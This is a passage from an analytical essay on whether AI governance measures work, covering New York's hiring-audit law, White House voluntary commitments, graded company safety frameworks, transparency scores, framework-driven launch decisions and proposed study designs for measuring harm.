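An employer that publishes a bad audit risks a discrimination suit. In interviews for a related study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, as one would expect if employers were withholding the bad ones.

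The published ratios can also make a tool look fairer than it is. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits published by November 2024, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many applicants had not stated their race or sex, and the researchers calculated that the missing answers could often hide a ratio below 0.8. Suppose the tool in the example above also rejected 60 people who had not stated their sex. If all 60 were women, the tool advanced 40 of 160 women, or 25%, and the true ratio is 0.5.

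In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city had flagged one problem among those companies and had received two complaints in two years, according to an IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants are often unaware that an AI tool is screening them, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025).

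The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Its enforcement agency has since gained money, staff and a commissioner from the Federal Trade Commission, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) expects it to be more aggressive. But better inspections would not fix the law's design, which still lets employers choose and pay their own auditors, as the polluting plants did under Gujarat's old system, and decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

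### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and openness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on these commitments with 30 yes-or-no questions, using evidence from its public documents up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17% on this measure, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

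A company that scored zero may still have acted, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish proof, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Apple signed only five months before the cut-off.

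High scores deserve as much caution. The researchers asked whether a company tested its models by trying to make them misbehave, whether outsiders took part and which risks the tests covered, but not how long the tests lasted or whether the company finished them before launch. OpenAI's high score covers the year in which it squeezed the final tests of GPT-4o into about a week.

The scores also can't show what the promises changed, because a company may already have been doing what it promised. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies making such commitments publish a report six months later explaining what they did differently as a result. The report would take little work, and a company that had changed nothing would have to admit it or make a false claim that others could check.

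### Grading the safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks score badly even when judged only on their written content. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. Anthropic's scored highest, with about a third of the available marks. The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit whose scale runs from 0% for a practice the framework never mentions to 100% for exemplary measures, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The low scores may partly reflect a demanding scale, but they also mean that many frameworks leave out precautions that are normal elsewhere.

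The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to grade conduct as well as documents. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the results. The table gives the overall scores, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, and the results for three of the six areas.

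| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Current harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | B | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | C- | C |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | D- |
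| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

Nine companies are too few to show whether frameworks reduce harms. The three with the best frameworks also have the best grades for current harms, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have published no framework, did better on harms than Meta and xAI, which have. An expert who admires a company's policies may also judge its products more kindly.

The grade for harms is a weak measure of harm because it relies heavily on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and publicly reported incidents. The institute admits that this probably understates the damage, because benchmarks miss things like self-harm and psychosis among users. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

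The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it is not a neutral observer. Companies earn marks on one of its indicators for answering its questionnaire, and on another for endorsing a statement it organised in October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could test its products carefully and do neither. SaferAI's low marks do not fully corroborate the institute's, because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for its section on frameworks.

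The experts' specific criticisms are more useful than the grades, because readers can check many of them against the documents. The experts found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its risk limits to a decision about release, and that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model was "only completed after some period of broad internal use", so employees were already using the model while outsiders were still testing it.

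An earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) described a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practice. By the summer of 2026, some companies had narrowed that gap by reducing their commitments. The experts found that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all weakened their earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

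Companies also seem to be disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Part of the fall may have come from the researchers changing their questions and adding companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But some companies had also stopped publishing facts they used to publish, which these changes can't explain.

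This index measures openness rather than safety. IBM scored 95, but a company could score high by publishing alarming test results in full. Companies that prepared their own reports for the researchers scored considerably higher than those that left the researchers to find the information, so the scores partly reflect effort. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. Without information about use and its effects, outsiders can't tell whether a framework is reducing harm.

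### Launches that a framework changed

The best evidence that frameworks change what companies do comes from individual launches. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added software that scans conversations for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and blocks it, and it tightened security around the model's weights. Its policy required these measures because Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not confirmed the danger.

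The policy probably affected this launch, because without it Anthropic could have waited for proof that the safeguards were needed. The company might have added some of them anyway, since it had been developing the blocking software for months. Anthropic also decided how demanding the policy would be, and had relaxed one of its security requirements eight days before the launch.

OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as having reached the "high" level in its framework and turned on the corresponding safeguards. Wan and colleagues note that several companies said they had to reduce biological risks before they could release a model. A company that only wanted good publicity would be unlikely to disclose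 that its product needed such changes.

OpenAI's pause over its Astra model is stronger evidence that frameworks change what companies do, because OpenAI's framework had committed it to stop work it wanted to do. But Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview even though its policy didn't require it to, so a delay alone doesn't show that a framework caused it.

Some of the restraint in 2026 came from the US government. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release in June, citing national security. *AISN #77* reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic had judged Fable 5 safe enough to release, so officials evidently wanted more caution than the company did. The government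 later lifted the restrictions, so it may have been too cautious.

The safeguards that frameworks prompted in these cases all concern weapons or hacking, so they are not evidence that frameworks protect unstable users from a chatbot's flattery.

### One requirement, two assessments

Almost every framework includes a requirement that companies assess risks before launch. The table shows two ways a hypothetical company could meet it before releasing a homework chatbot for teenagers.

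| | An assessment that ticks the box | An assessment that could change the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it starts | Two days before the announced launch | Before anyone sets a launch date |
| Question | Could users see harmful content? | How often does the chatbot respond badly when a teenager hints at suicide late in a long conversation? |
| Evidence | The product manager's opinion | 1,000 simulated conversations, judged by people who don't work for the product manager |
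| Limit set beforehand | The risk must be "acceptable" | No more than one bad response |
| Result | "Low, after mitigation" | Nine bad responses |
| What happens next | The chatbot launches as planned | The launch waits until the chatbot passes a new set of conversations |

Either assessment would leave the company with a signed and dated document, so an auditor who checks only that the document exists would pass both.

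The limit is one bad response because a chatbot that failed in 0.5% of such conversations would average about five failures in 1,000, and would have one or none only about 4% of the time. A result of one or none is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 0.5%. Two failures would be weaker evidence, because a chatbot with a 0.5% failure rate would have two or fewer about 12% of the time.

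The retest needs new conversations, because engineers may have corrected the chatbot's answers to the old ones without fixing the underlying fault. The simulated teenagers may also behave differently from real ones, so the company should start with a small group of users and check their conversations for bad responses. A chief executive could still launch despite nine failures, but would have to overrule a written limit.

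If the chatbot had passed the first time, the company would have launched on schedule. The assessment would still have been worthwhile, because a failing result would have stopped the launch. An outsider can't tell this from the launch date alone, so the company should record the limit before it runs the test.

### Why a fall in incidents is hard to prove

None of these scores measures injuries. Comparing the number of incidents at companies with good and bad frameworks could easily give the wrong answer about whether frameworks prevent injuries.

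Companies that look hard for incidents find more of them. Suppose a careful company has 10 serious incidents in a year and finds 8, while a careless company has 20 and finds 4. If both publish what they find, the careless company looks twice as safe. A company that adopts a good framework may see its count rise for the same reason.

Public lists of incidents are also hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database, whose editors rely mainly on news reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024, up from 149 the year before. The increase could mean that AI did more harm, that more people used it, or that journalists paid more attention. Harm from a bad loan decision or a private conversation with a chatbot may never reach the news.

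Companies with frameworks also differ from those without. The six companies that scored highest on the White House commitments were the six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers. They can afford large safety teams, but they also build the most capable models and have some of the largest audiences. OpenAI scored highest and still faces more than a dozen lawsuits by injured users and their families. A fair comparison needs the number of users as well as the number of injuries. A chatbot that seriously harms one user in 10 million would injure 80 people if it had ChatGPT's 800 million users, while a far more dangerous one that harms one in 10,000 would injure only 10 if it had 100,000 users.

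A fall in incidents after a company adopts a governance framework may not be due to the framework. Companies often adopt one after a scandal, when incidents might have fallen anyway because the scandal was unusually bad. Models also change every few months, so a later fall may come from a better model rather than better management.

Even when reporting is honest, there is no agreement on what to measure. California's SB 53 focuses on catastrophes, the Future of Life Institute relies heavily on benchmarks, and New York's auditors calculate ratios that compare results for different groups of applicants. There is no common unit for an unfair rejection, a leaked medical record and a suicide. Researchers will probably have to study one kind of harm at a time, and a framework may reduce one kind without affecting another.

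### What data would settle the question

Companies that use AI are easier to study than those that build it, because thousands of companies use it. New York could require all large employers to report which hiring tools they use and their selection figures, including for tools they consider exempt. The city could then inspect a random sample of these employers and compare selection ratios at inspected and uninspected employers a year later. California's random safety inspections allowed a similar comparison of workplace injuries.

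The EU's rules for high-risk AI start to apply to hiring tools in December 2027. Britain is not bound by them, so researchers will have another chance to test whether regulation changes what companies do. By measuring the tools' error and rejection rates in both places now, they can see whether the EU's figures improve more after the rules start. If they wait until 2028, they will have no earlier figures for comparison.

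Only a dozen or so developers lead the field, too few for a convincing comparison between companies. But each releases many products and updates, so researchers could compare launches instead. Before each launch, the developer would send a regulator the planned date, its tests and the results that would stop the launch. Afterwards it would report what it found, what it changed and who decided. Outside investigators would then count one agreed type of serious harm per million users.

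To test whether outside review works, a regulator would have to choose at random which ordinary launches get an outside team to repeat the developer's tests, because companies review their riskiest products most thoroughly. If the outside teams often got worse results than the developers, and the launches they reviewed harmed fewer users than the others, that would be good evidence that it works. If the reviews changed nothing, companies could spend the money on something else.

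Regulators should not leave a product to chance in this way if it might help someone build a biological weapon. For those dangers, researchers can only examine companies' decisions. They would need to know how often a test result crossed a preset limit, and whether the company then did what it had promised.
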